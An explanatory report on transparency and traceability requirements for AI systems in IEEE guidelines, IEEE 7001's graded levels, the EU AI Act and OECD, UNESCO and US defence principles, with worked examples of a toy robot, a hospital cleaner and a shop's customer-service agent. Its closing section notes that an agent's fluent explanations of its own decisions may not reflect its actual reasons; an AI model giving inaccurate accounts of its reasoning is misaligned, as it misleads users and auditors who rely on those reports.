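# Transparency and traceability requirements for AI systems in ethics guidelines and technical standards

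## What are designers asked to do, and by which documents?

Transparency and traceability requirements are rules and recommendations about what designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems should tell others about a system, what they should write down while building it, and what records the system should keep so that people can later find out why it acted as it did. Transparency roughly means giving a particular group of people honest information about a system and its behaviour in a form they can use. Traceability is the ability to follow a result back to the events, data, software versions and human decisions that produced it. Official documents give competing definitions of both terms, but the practical demand is easier to state, and a group of engineers and ethicists did so in December 2016.

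In 2016 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body of more than 400,000 members that also publishes technical standards, released a long draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* for public comment. Its committee on research and design methods asked technologists to "characterize what their algorithms or systems are going to do" through transparent and traceable standards. The committee wanted this characterisation to be as predictive as possible, but said that, given the nature of the systems, it might have to be "more retrospective and mitigation oriented".

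### Prediction and reconstruction

The passage does not define what characterising a system involves. An engineer would naturally read it as stating what the system will do, under which conditions and with what error rates. In one of the chapter's examples, the committee complained that cars could already download new parking software without an independent reviewer establishing the limits of its use. A predictive characterisation, issued before the download, would state that the software can park the car in daylight in bays above a certain length, with at most one collision in a stated number of attempts. A retrospective one, written after a collision, would give the software version, the sensor readings, and the computation that led the software to treat an occupied space as free.

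Only a prediction lets a buyer or regulator decide whether to accept the system, and only a prediction can be discredited by later events. Reconstruction comes too late to help the person the car hit, but it may prevent another accident. Reconstruction also requires the car to save its sensor readings, because they can't be recovered once discarded. Mitigation limits harm that designers failed to foresee, for instance by keeping a way to withdraw the parking software quickly.

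However, the committee set no threshold for when a designer may give up on prediction. A developer who has hardly tested a system can therefore rely on reconstruction, just like one who has tested it thoroughly and found it erratic.

### Why opaque components prompted the demand

The demand appears under the heading "Use of black-box components", meaning parts whose inner workings their own developers do not fully understand. IEEE named deep machine learning as a growing source of such parts. It said that developers would probably be unable, for the foreseeable future, to guarantee that their systems operate as intended in every circumstance, but that responsibility for errors and harms stayed with the humans who design, build, test and employ them. Something like the 2016 demand follows from these two claims, because people who must answer for a system they cannot guarantee owe others at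 least an account of it.

A developer might not understand her own product, but a program built from explicit rules avoids this problem. For example, a bank's programmer might write a rule that refuses a loan if repayments would exceed 40 per cent of the applicant's income. Anyone who reads the rule can predict what the program will do with a new applicant. An applicant who is refused can trace the decision to that one line and ask the programmer why she chose 40 per cent.

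A learned model comes about differently. The developer picks a general formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters, and collects examples of past cases. The EU's AI Act, whose current text is set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines training data as data for training a system "through fitting its learnable parameters", and fitting is the right word. In the simplest version the formula might be

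score = w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + b

Training begins with arbitrary values for w₁, w₂ and b. A computer calculates scores for thousands of past borrowers and compares them with what those borrowers went on to do. It sums up the mismatch in a single number, the loss L. Then it shifts each parameter a little in the direction that makes the loss smaller:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size, and ∂L/∂w measures how fast the loss changes as w changes. The computer repeats this update many times, without anyone writing a lending rule. This procedure is called gradient descent.

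With three parameters this hardly matters. A negative w₂ means that debt counts against the applicant, and a clerk could work out any score by hand. Deep learning stacks many such formulas in layers, passing the outputs of each layer through nonlinear functions to the next, and a large model has billions of parameters. Its developer can print every parameter and check every multiplication, but she generally cannot say what a given parameter is for, because its effect depends on a great many others and the same parameter is used to compute answers to unrelated inputs. So she learns how the model behaves mostly by running it, which tells her directly only about the cases she tried.

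In its chapter on advanced AI, the 2016 IEEE draft compares AI systems with brains, which are very hard to understand and which natural selection produced by simple hill-climbing, keeping whatever worked slightly better. IEEE expected realistic AI systems to fall somewhere between brains and a perfectly understandable design, since they combine human engineering with hill-climbing methods such as gradient descent. Expert systems and other symbolic AI, which work from explicit rules and facts, are near the understandable end, so asking designers to predict their behavior is much less demanding. EU legislators put these systems under a separate heading from machine learning when they drew up a list of AI technologies in 2026.

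Secrecy can also keep a system opaque to outsiders, however simple it is inside. The 2016 committee accepted that details of algorithms contain intellectual property that companies cannot release to the public. It also reported the law professor Frank Pasquale's reply that, however complex a credit score may be, he still wants to know which data sets went into it and does not want health data among them. Describing the inputs does not require understanding the parameters. The committee reported, but did not settle, a disagreement over whether understandable systems must perform worse. Michael Kearns had suggested that society would have to make algorithms less effective to get transparency, while others thought new forms of oversight could avoid this loss of effectiveness. The draft also raises a stricter option, under which a bank that cannot give customers a narrative account of its loan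 decisions would lose access to some government licences or privileges.

### The flight recorder

IEEE compares the retrospective half of the demand to a flight data recorder. "Algorithmic traceability" can give insight into the computations that led to questionable or dangerous behaviour, much as investigators use a flight recorder's readings, such as altitude, airspeed and the position of the controls, to reconstruct what happened in a crash.

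The comparison with flight recording makes "retrospective" more specific. Recording has to run on every flight, because nobody knows beforehand which one will need investigating. The record also has to make sense without the designers' help, because the investigator who reads it did not design the aircraft.

The comparison with flight recorders also makes AI failures look a little easier to diagnose than they are. Investigators can diagnose a stall from recorded airspeed and nose angle because they have a good theory of how wings work. They have no comparable theory for learned models, so a complete record of a model's arithmetic might not reveal why the system failed, even if every calculation was correct. The committee seems to have recognized this difficulty. It told technologists to look for indirect ways to validate results and detect harms where processes stay opaque, and it wanted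 engineers to use black-box components "only with extraordinary caution and ethical care".

### What the 2019 edition changed

The first full edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* came out in 2019, after two rounds of public comment that produced more than five hundred pages of feedback. It kept the central sentence nearly word for word, but under the new wording technologists should characterise their systems "via documentation, audits, and transparent and traceable standards". This is a practical improvement because a company can write documentation and commission an audit without waiting for a standards committee, and in 2016 IEEE's own standard on transparency was still only a project.

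In the new edition, the committee also added that people need access to remedy, because some harm will come first if characterisation has to be retrospective. It asked companies to carry out ethical due diligence before they deploy a system. Ideally, an international body such as IEEE or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would define what that involves; failing that, each corporation should draw up its own standards. This fallback is weak because it lets a company set the standards it has to meet.

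The 2019 passage drops the warning about extraordinary caution and the sentence that left responsibility with the humans who design, build, test and employ the system. But it requires engineers to mitigate the risks of opaque components, which the 2016 text had required only "where possible". By 2019 the committee may have come to see these components as a normal part of a system that engineers must manage, rather than something they might avoid.

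A separate call for better technical documentation immediately follows this passage. The 2016 draft already had an issue called "Poor documentation hinders ethical design", and the same chapter in the December 2017 draft, IEEE's *Methodologies to Guide Ethical Research and Design*, repeated it almost unchanged. In 2019 IEEE added the argument that, although people often take AI systems to be inherently inscrutable, the lack of transparency is "often the result of human decision", for example when documentation leaves out a system's limitations and assumptions. This usefully corrects the black-box passage, because outsiders are missing information that somebody knew and never wrote down, as well as information lost in the system's parameters.

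Engineers should document the finished product and its data flows, performance, limitations and risks. They should also document the training data, the algorithms and components, and the results of monitoring the system's behaviour. Earlier drafts also asked for the "ethical values" prominent in the engineering process, but the 2019 edition replaced these with "behaviors and practices", which are easier for an auditor to check.

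The general principles at the front of the same edition include the rule that the basis of a particular decision "should always be discoverable", but the methods chapter acknowledges that some processes will remain somewhat opaque. These statements are hard to reconcile for a large learned model, unless "basis" means much less than the model's actual reasons, such as the data and the version behind a decision.

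### Guidelines, standards and harmonised standards

*Ethically Aligned Design* is a non-binding ethics guideline, a published set of principles and recommendations that organisations may adopt or ignore. Havens, the initiative's executive director, wrote in *Ethically Aligned Standards* (2017) that the guideline "is not a professional code of ethics". A disclaimer in IEEE's *Executive Summary* of the 2017 draft states that the recommendations are the informed opinions of committee members and do not represent IEEE's position. The governing board of IEEE's standards association endorsed the 2019 edition, but offered it for "consideration and guidance".

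It is not a standard either. One stated goal of the initiative was to recommend standards for others to write, and by 2019 its work had inspired fourteen standards projects, including the one that became IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems. A technical standard is a document that a standards body approves through a formal procedure. It sets requirements, marked by "shall", and recommendations, marked by "should". The advantage over a guideline is that an assessor can check which requirements a product meets. Like guidelines, standards are normally voluntary, although a customer can write one into a contract and a law can rely on one.

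European law gives some technical standards legal effect. A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission to the European standards organisations. For AI, two of these, CEN and CENELEC, draft the text in a joint committee called JTC 21. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A product that complies with the cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they prove otherwise. An uncited standard has no such effect. The Commission gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new standard.

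It asked for standards in ten areas, some of which correspond to the two parts of the 2016 demand. Accuracy, robustness and information for users relate to prediction, while record-keeping through logs relates to reconstruction.

### The EU AI Act in brief

Nathalie Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most attempts to govern AI around the world have been ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules. The heaviest technical duties in those rules, the AI Act of 2024, apply to two groups of high-risk systems. The first is stand-alone systems that count as high-risk because of how they are used in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, although the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that not every system in those areas qualifies. The second is AI embedded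 in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and medical devices.

The Act places its duties on organisations, whereas IEEE addressed "technologists". A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in the course of its work. If a company sells software that sorts job applications and a supermarket chain uses it to hire staff, the company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The provider has most of the duties to document and characterise the system.

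Few of these duties apply yet. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted a month before that date, postponed them, partly because the harmonised standards were late. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The reasons for the duties did not change. The preamble still lists "unpredictable model behaviour" and a lack of transparency among the risks inherent to AI systems, which is close to what worried the IEEE committee ten years earlier. Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

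## What do "transparency" and "traceability" mean?

Many others besides EU legislators worry about a lack of transparency. In 2019 Anna Jobin and colleagues surveyed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found transparency in 73 (87 per cent), making it the most common principle. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) cite the survey in *IEEE P7001*, their account of a draft standard on transparency, but add that each guideline gives its own vague definition of the term.

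The 87 per cent therefore measures how widely a word is used. A guideline that only calls for chatbots to identify themselves as machines counts the same as one that calls for investigators to be able to reconstruct a crash. The count is also seven years old. It predates UNESCO's Recommendation on the ethics of AI and the technical standards IEEE 7001 and ISO/IEC 12792, whose definitions don't agree with each other either.

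### One decision or the whole product

The 2019 edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* defines a transparent system as one where people can discover how and why it made a particular decision. For example, if a supermarket chain uses bought-in software to sort job applications, an applicant whom the software rejects will probably want to know why, and transparency would help her find out. Accident investigators, courts, certifiers and the general public also need transparency, each at a different level. IEEE warned that achieving it may take a significant share of the resources for developing a system.

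A newer international standard, ISO/IEC 12792, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), sets an easier test. It defines transparency as the property of a system that stakeholders receive relevant information about it, which can include its features, limitations, data and design choices. The software company could probably meet this definition with a good manual that never mentions the applicant. The taxonomy is a sorted list of things a company might disclose. Its drafters worked with JTC 21, the European standards committee, so this broad sense of the word may well spread.

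The manual would be more useful to the supermarket, though. Before buying, its managers need to know how often the software rejects people who would have made good staff, and they can't learn that from an explanation of a single rejection. IEEE covers this under a separate principle called effectiveness, where it asks developers for valid measurements and, when these come from samples, an account of the sampling error. So a system could be fully transparent by IEEE's 2019 definition even if nobody knew how well it worked.

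The draft of IEEE 7001 is meant to cover both kinds of information. Winfield and colleagues report that it defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented in a form that is meaningful to the stakeholder. Because designers are included, the definition covers development records and manuals as well as whatever the system itself displays. The word "honest" excludes false and deceptive information, which the other official definitions don't do explicitly. Without that requirement, a company might call itself transparent after giving a misleadingly flattering account of its product.

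The condition about causes is probably too narrow. If a manufacturer reports that its software wrongly rejects 3 per cent of suitable applicants, buyers learn a lot about the product but nothing about why it makes those mistakes. It would be better to keep the conditions that information be honest and usable, but widen this one to cover information about a system and its behaviour in general.

The draft also distinguishes transparency from explainability, which it defines as the extent to which non-experts can access a system's internal state and the way it makes decisions. A fault report can make a care robot transparent to an engineer without making it explainable to the man it looks after, who would rather ask "why did you do that?" and get an answer in ordinary language. In the published version of the standard, IEEE says explainability matters in practice because people have less confidence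 in a robot that behaves in puzzling ways, and so use it less.

### Guidelines from governments

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by a High-Level Expert Group, made transparency one of seven requirements and divided it into traceability, explainability and communication. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do. Unusually, the group also wanted AI business models to be transparent. For example, how a free chatbot's owner makes money might be the most useful thing to know for someone who asks it which washing machine to buy.

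An assessment list accompanied the guidelines. Organisations tested a first version between June and December 2019, and the group presented the final version, ALTAI, in July 2020. Developers and deployers fill in the checklist themselves, so it may help a willing company but gives outsiders no reason to believe the answers.

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) in the same spring. The Recommendation describes itself as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, but it is not binding and sets no requirements that an assessor could check. In the current text, from 2024, transparency has four parts. People should get a general understanding of AI systems, including their capabilities and limitations, and should know when they are interacting with one. They should also get plain information on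 the data, factors or logic that led to an output, and people harmed by an output should get enough information to challenge it.

The OECD adds the words "where feasible and useful" only to information on how an output came about. A developer who does not know why a model rejected an applicant can rely on this exception, but must still give the applicant the means to challenge the result. It isn't obvious what those means would be, but perhaps the applicant could show that the software misread a date on the form or accepted somebody with an almost identical record.

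UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation is stricter. When an AI application has lasting, hard-to-reverse or otherwise risky effects on someone, the outcome counts as transparent only if a meaningful explanation comes with the decision. UNESCO lets organisations balance transparency against privacy, safety and security, but does not accept difficulty alone as a reason for leaving a decision unexplained. Taken literally, this would rule out using large learned models in hiring until they can be explained. In practice, a lot depends on what counts as "meaningful", which UNESCO leaves open.

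### Where traceability belongs

The European Commission's expert group treats traceability as part of transparency. The OECD moved its text on traceability to the principle on accountability when it revised its principles in 2024. Under that principle, organisations that build or run AI systems should ensure traceability for data sets, processes and decisions, so that people can analyse a system's outputs and respond to inquiries.

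The OECD's arrangement seems clearer because a system can have either property without the other. If a company keeps excellent records but shows them only when a court asks, its system is traceable without being transparent to anyone outside. The reverse also happens, as when a company publishes a frank description of a product's weaknesses but keeps no record of which version it sold to whom.

The US Department of Defense relates the two terms in a third way, treating transparency as part of traceability. "Traceable" is one of five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted on 21 February 2020. It requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, the development processes and the operational methods, including "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". Records matter mainly as a means to that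 understanding, so complete records would not be enough if nobody in the department could make sense of them. The principle gives the department no obligations to the public.

The Department of Defense based the five principles on advice from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers. According to a footnote in the board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, the board chose the word "traceable" to align with the OECD's principles. The two versions share little beyond the word, since the OECD asks for a trail that permits analysis and does not mention what staff understand. The department changed the board's phrase "technical experts" to "relevant personnel", which could include the commanders and operators who use a system.

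The principle's current influence is less clear. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes a January 2026 strategy that does not mention ethical AI use and treats "responsible AI" with suspicion. But nine months later, *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, still described the department's approach to responsible AI as a way of implementing its ethical principles.

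| Document | What people should learn | Who should learn it | Place of traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethically Aligned Design*, IEEE, 2019 | How and why a system made a particular decision | Users, creators, investigators, courts, the public | Part of transparency |
| Draft of IEEE 7001, in Winfield and colleagues | The causes of an action, decision or behaviour | Users, the public, certifiers, investigators, lawyers | Part of transparency, for past events |
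| Expert group's guidelines, European Commission | The data, system and business model, its abilities and limits, the reasons for decisions | The stakeholder concerned | Part of transparency |
| AI principles, OECD | Abilities and limits, the presence of AI, the basis of an output where feasible | Stakeholders, above all those affected | Part of accountability |
| UNESCO's Recommendation | How each stage of a system works, the reasons for decisions that affect rights | People affected, the public | Close to both explainability and accountability |
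| "Traceable" principle, Department of Defense | The technology, its development and its operation | The department's own relevant personnel | The principle itself, with transparency inside it |
| 12792, ISO/IEC | Features, limitations, data, design choices | Any stakeholder | Absent from the definition |

### Three directions of tracing

Some of this disorder arises because people use "traceability" for three different jobs.

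Tracing an outcome means working back from a single result to whatever produced it. For the rejected applicant, that is the form she sent, the version of the model that scored it, the cut-off score, and the recruiter who confirmed the rejection. IEEE's comparison with a flight recorder is about this kind of tracing, and so is Winfield and colleagues' discussion of tracing past events to help investigators.

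Tracing a trained model means following it back to the data, code and earlier versions it came from. A company can do this even when no particular decision has gone wrong. For example, if a supplier admits that a batch of old hiring records was corrupt, the software company can find out which of its models were trained on that batch. The Defense Innovation Board largely meant this kind of tracing for the development phase, where it wanted to know where data came from, why it was collected and what it contained.

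Two lines show how these fit together:

model = train(data, code, settings)

outcome = model(input)

Tracing the outcome recovers the terms of the lower line, and tracing the model recovers those of the upper line. With both, the applicant's lawyer can trace her rejection back to the training data, but only as a whole. The records won't show him which of several hundred thousand past applicants caused the unfavorable score, because training blends the influence of all of them into the same parameters.

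Some models also keep learning after release, so their training never finishes. The Defense Innovation Board accepted that nobody could trace all of the data in such a system. It suggested automatically probing the system with hypothetical cases to check for bias and brittleness and to build a history of its performance. This is a sensible substitute, but an investigator could use that history only to see how the model behaved at a given time, not which data it had learned from by then.

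Tracing a requirement means following it forward, from a demand made before the system existed to the evidence that the system meets it. Suppose the supermarket's contract prohibits the software from taking an applicant's age into account. An engineer would record links from that requirement to the part of the design, code or data meant to satisfy it, and to the test that checks it. None of the definitions in the guidelines covers this kind of tracing, although the board wanted users of data and models to have access to requirements and design specifications.

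A company can handle one of these kinds of traceability well and neglect the others. It may know that version 4.2 rejected the applicant but not what data that version was trained on. It may also have a passing test for every requirement in the contract but keep no log, so it cannot show that version 4.2 was running that day. If a guideline calls for "traceability" without specifying which kind, a company can supply whichever is cheapest. The OECD's wording is better than most because it mentions both data sets and outputs, but its "decisions made during the AI system lifecycle" could mean the developers' choices, the system's outputs, or both.

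### Four hard cases

Suppose a company publishes all the weights of a large model, but nobody understands what they do. Winfield and colleagues list this problem among the difficulties the working group faced in drafting IEEE 7001. The group had to consider whether something is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but cannot understand the behaviour that emerges. The model is at least partly transparent under the ISO/IEC definition, because researchers have received information that is relevant to them. It is not transparent under IEEE's 2019 definition, because nobody can discover why it gave a particular answer. UNESCO wants people to understand how each algorithmic building block functions and what it contributes to the outcome, but in a deep network they can mostly understand only how each block functions.

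Publishing the weights is still useful because outsiders can run tests that the company didn't think of or didn't want to run, which can improve everyone's predictions of what the model will do. But weights reveal little about the training data, so they don't help much with tracing the model. UNESCO says that transparency may require companies to share code or data sets where there are serious threats to human rights. For tracing, the data would often be more useful than the code.

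In the next case, a hospital robot injures a patient, and its maker hands over a complete but unreadable log, with billions of sensor readings and intermediate results. IEEE warned in 2019 that the people operating a system might not have the expertise to decipher its records. The OECD asks for traceability that enables analysis, so a log that nobody can analyse falls short even if it is complete. The log also doesn't meet the draft of IEEE 7001, because it doesn't reach the investigator in a meaningful form.

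The maker could have the robot summarise the log in plain language, but members of the working group disagreed about whether that would be an improvement. Winfield and colleagues report that a summary is the system's interpretation of events and could introduce errors or bias. The investigator is better off with both the raw log and the summary, provided she can check at least the important steps of the summary against the readings.

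A secret scoring rule raises almost the opposite problem. Idaho, for example, used an automated formula to allocate benefits to adults with developmental disabilities and did not disclose the formula to recipients. In 2016 a judge ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the programme "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights". An examination of the tool found flawed data, statistical errors and disproportionate results for different groups. The Defense Innovation Board, which recounts the case, was not certain that the tool was AI, since it may have been just a mathematical formula.

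If so, the state's own experts could presumably have followed it line by line. That would largely satisfy the Defense Department's principle, which requires only that relevant personnel understand a system. The formula would fail the other definitions, most clearly the OECD's, because the people it harmed had no information with which to challenge it. Those definitions are more convincing here, because competent outsiders can find errors of this kind once they see the data and the formula, while the insiders who had both kept using the tool. The board discusses Idaho under its principle on bias, not under "traceable", which suggests that it did not regard secrecy towards the people affected as a failure of traceability.

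Finally, the definitions differ on a chatbot that tells every user it is a machine and tells them nothing else. The principles of robotics from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which Winfield and colleagues describe as the first national-level policy on AI, say that a robot should not deceive vulnerable users and that "their machine nature should be transparent". The chatbot might satisfy those principles, but it would meet only one of the four parts of the OECD's principle. It would not meet IEEE's 2019 definition at all, because users would not learn why it gave a particular answer.

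Under the draft of IEEE 7001, the chatbot could comply with the standard without meeting the standard's own definition of transparency. Its announcement does not explain the causes of its behaviour, so it is not transparency as the draft defines the word. But the draft also sets graded levels for each group of stakeholders, and a system complies if it reaches the lowest level for at least one group. For the general public, the lowest level is that an autonomous system identifies itself as one. In a worked example, Winfield and colleagues award that level to an imaginary robot teddy bear because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes up. They say that it would be misleading to call a system compliant without also reporting its level for each group.

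## Can transparency be measured?

The rule that a toy bear can meet by announcing that it is a robot comes from IEEE 7001. The drafters believed this was the first attempt at a standard on transparency. According to IEEE (2022), the project was approved on 7 December 2016, the month the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* came out, and the standard was published on 4 March 2022. The standard is free to read. It applies to systems that make their own decisions in response to input, from driverless cars to chatbots. IEEE is particularly interested in systems that could cause physical, economic or reputational harm. The standard covers training data but not what one system discloses to another.

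Transparency can be graded, even though it isn't a physical quantity like energy consumption. Winfield and colleagues started from the fact that people can find out more about some systems than about others. After an accident, for example, an investigator may be able to draw up a detailed timeline or may discover nothing. The drafters turned such differences into thresholds on a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the maximum achievable). They chose this scale as a compromise between fine grading and levels that differ noticeably from each other.

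### Five groups with a scale each

The standard has a separate scale for each of five groups, because they need different information. In a nursing home with a care robot, for example, a resident who wants to know what the robot will do if he falls belongs to the first group, users. His visiting daughter belongs to the second group, the wider public and bystanders, and may want to know whether the robot is filming her. Level 1 of the bystanders' scale only requires a system to identify itself as a machine, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects.

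Safety certifiers decide whether the robot may be used in the home. They need evidence of verification, which shows that the robot was built correctly, and of validation, which shows that it was the right robot to build. At the lowest level, they get documents on both, including a technical specification. Higher levels may require source code, everything needed to repeat the tests and, if the robot uses machine learning, the composition and origin of its training data.

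If the robot injures someone, accident investigators need to know what happened around it and, ideally, inside it. Lawyers and expert witnesses then interpret the investigators' findings in court or for an insurer. They can use everything the other groups receive, but the scale for lawyers and expert witnesses mostly concerns the manufacturer. In the drafters' worked examples, a company reaches level 1 with certified quality management, level 2 with an ethical risk assessment, level 3 with established processes of ethical governance, and level 4 with complete audit trails for all of these.

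At every level, an assessor determines whether the system demonstrably has the required property. The answer is yes or no, with no error rate or partial score.

The working group also had to decide how hard the levels should be to meet. If they described good current practice, most well-designed systems would score highly and their makers would have little reason to improve. The group therefore set level 1 at what such systems already offered or could easily add, and made the higher levels progressively more demanding. Some of the higher levels required techniques that were still being researched.

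### The levels for users and investigators

The levels below are from the draft, in the shortened version for robots that Winfield and colleagues give. The draft left Level 5 for users undefined, so the definition below comes from the summary of the standard in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025).

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings for playback |
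| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A dated log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements |
| 3 | An explanation in response to "why did you just do that?" | A log that follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if …?" | The reasons for those decisions, in the log |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

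At least in the draft, Level 1 for users requires the manual to predict what the robot will do. Winikoff and colleagues summarise this level more loosely, as general information on how the system works, including its data where relevant. Some of the difference may arise because the drafters shortened the text for robots. The difference still matters for learned systems, because a manufacturer can describe in general terms how a chatbot works without being able to list what it will do in every circumstance. The looser wording makes the level easier to reach but less useful to the manual's reader.

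The interactive version at level 2 could let a nurse put a simulated trolley in the robot's path and watch what happens. Level 3 deals with a single past action. Level 4 returns to future behaviour, and the drafters' examples are questions a vulnerable person might ask, such as what the robot would do if he forgot to take his medicine. He can use the answers to learn how the robot behaves. A system at level 5 would explain itself continuously, without waiting for a question, and would presumably tell a nervous new resident more than it would tell a nurse who has worked with it for a year.

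For investigators, level 1 works much like a dashboard camera. The recording might show the robot driving into a resident, but not what the robot sensed. At level 2, the log might show that its distance sensor reported an empty corridor, which would suggest that the sensor was at fault. Level 3 also records decisions such as "turn left" and uses a standard format, so investigators don't have to learn a new one for each manufacturer.

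Level 4 is much harder, because the logger needs access to the internal processes of the robot's control system. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* gives driverless cars as an example of what happens without this access. Their simple recorders showed what had gone wrong but not why. A robot that works from explicit rules can log the rule that applied, but a learned model may have nothing to log except numbers that nobody can interpret.

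The standard requires tools for reading the log only at level 5. A manufacturer could therefore reach level 4 with a log that investigators can hardly use, although the standard defines transparency as requiring information in a meaningful form. Requiring readable records at level 2, when the log contains less information, might have been better.

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also has everything required at levels 1 to 3. The users' levels are not cumulative, so a designer may leave out the manual but still provide the simulation or build a robot that answers "what if" questions.

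When levels are cumulative, only six combinations can occur, so a single number from 0 to 5 shows exactly which levels a system meets. The scale for users is a checklist with numbered items. Five items that may each be present or absent can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and a single number would hide much of this information. Winfield and colleagues therefore list every level a system meets, writing "1, 2" where one might expect "2".

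Even the cumulative scales only rank systems. Adding a basic data log to a robot is routine engineering, while logging the reasons for its decisions may be a research project, yet each can raise the score by one. Averaging the five groups' scores would make no sense either. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) points out that some generative AI models are more transparent in communicating with users, while others are more transparent about how they are built and governed. An average could make two such models look identical.

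### Assessing a toy

The standard sets out two procedures. A System Transparency Assessment scores a system that already exists, and a System Transparency Specification sets target levels for one that a company is planning or designing. Winfield and colleagues illustrate each with a fictional robot.

RoboTED, the teddy bear, connects over Wi-Fi to a chatbot in the cloud. It has cameras for eyes, recognises faces and can shuffle and crawl. An ethical risk assessment under the British standard BS 8611 preceded the transparency assessment. Robohub's *RoboTed* explains that the standard counts anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being as an ethical harm. A child might become addicted to the bear or come to believe that it cares for her, and hackers might break into it. The first design also had no data log, which would have made an accident almost impossible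 to investigate, so the drafters assume that the manufacturer has added one.

With that change, the bear reaches levels 1 and 2 for users. Parents can read in the manual about addiction, deception and over-trust, and about how to check that the bear has deleted personal data. An online visual guide covers level 2. The bear reaches only level 1 for the public, by announcing itself. It reaches level 2 for certifiers, who can see a safety certificate under the European standard for electric toys and a description of how the manufacturer validated the bear. It also reaches level 2 for investigators because of the new log, and for lawyers because they can obtain the ethical risk assessment.

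The scores are easy to follow, but the investigators' level creates a privacy problem. Because it is cumulative, the bear must also meet level 1, which requires it to record its surroundings for playback, often in a child's bedroom. The risk assessment had already listed poor protection of images and voice clips as a hazard. Winfield and colleagues accept that transparency can conflict with privacy, and mention that the bear's explanations might reveal personal information about the child. They want an ethical risk assessment to inform the choice of levels, so a manufacturer could decide that a toy should score lower.

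### Specifying a hospital cleaner

The second fictional company, nextVac, makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to sell one to hospitals and care homes. It talks to healthcare staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors, then writes its transparency specification before designing the product. The design then undergoes an ethical risk assessment, and the company repeats the process until it has a feasible product that meets its customers' needs.

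The target for nextVac's users is levels 1 and 2, with a manual on use and maintenance and an interactive guide. The cleaner will not answer "why" and "what if" questions because it has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate. The target for bystanders is also levels 1 and 2. It will be obvious that the robot is a machine, physical cues will show where its sensors are, and public information will explain what data it stores.

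It aims for level 3 for certifiers, which it will meet by supplying a simulation of the robot as well as the usual descriptions. It also aims for level 3 for investigators, by logging high-level decisions, and forgoes levels 4 and 5 because the robot won't learn and has limited capabilities. For lawyers it aims for level 4, since it already has certified quality management, ethical governance and audit trails, and will carry out the risk assessment anyway.

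Winfield and colleagues see particular value in requiring a company to justify the levels it does not aim for. This seems to be the most useful part of the procedure, because customers can dispute a written reason. For example, a facilities manager might reply that even if the cleaner has few behaviours, staff will want to know why it stops in front of a fire door.

The investigators' level is less well worked out. Level 3 requires a log that follows an existing standard, and Winfield and colleagues say that no such standard existed for robots in general in 2021. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) later proposed a draft with fields for a robot's decisions and the reasons for them, but only as a first version for discussion. The nextVac outline also says that the robot's log will contain no personal data, yet level 3 includes level 1, so the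 robot must be able to play back what happened around it on a ward full of patients. Distance sensors might record this without identifiable images, but the outline doesn't discuss that option.

### A customer-service agent

RoboTED's chatbot only talks to a child, whereas a current AI customer-service agent can look things up and act on people's accounts. The following example was invented for this report, and its scores apply the levels above but have no official standing. An online furniture shop licenses a language model from a large AI company and uses it to build an agent that answers questions, finds orders, changes delivery details and grants refunds of up to £100.

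For users, the agent meets level 1 on the looser wording, because a help page describes what it can do and when it passes a customer to a human. It misses level 2 because there is no interactive guide. If a customer asks why it refused her refund, it replies in fluent English that she returned the chair after the 30-day limit. It will also say what it would have done on day 29, so it appears to meet levels 3 and 4.

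A strict assessor might withhold both, because the standard's definition of transparency requires honest information and the shop has never checked whether these answers match what the agent does. Winikoff and colleagues found the same problem when they asked ChatGPT to recommend activities for visitors to a city and explain its choices. ChatGPT did better than they expected at providing explanations, but they found no information on any measures to make the explanations reflect the actual reasons, and concluded that nobody could rely on them.

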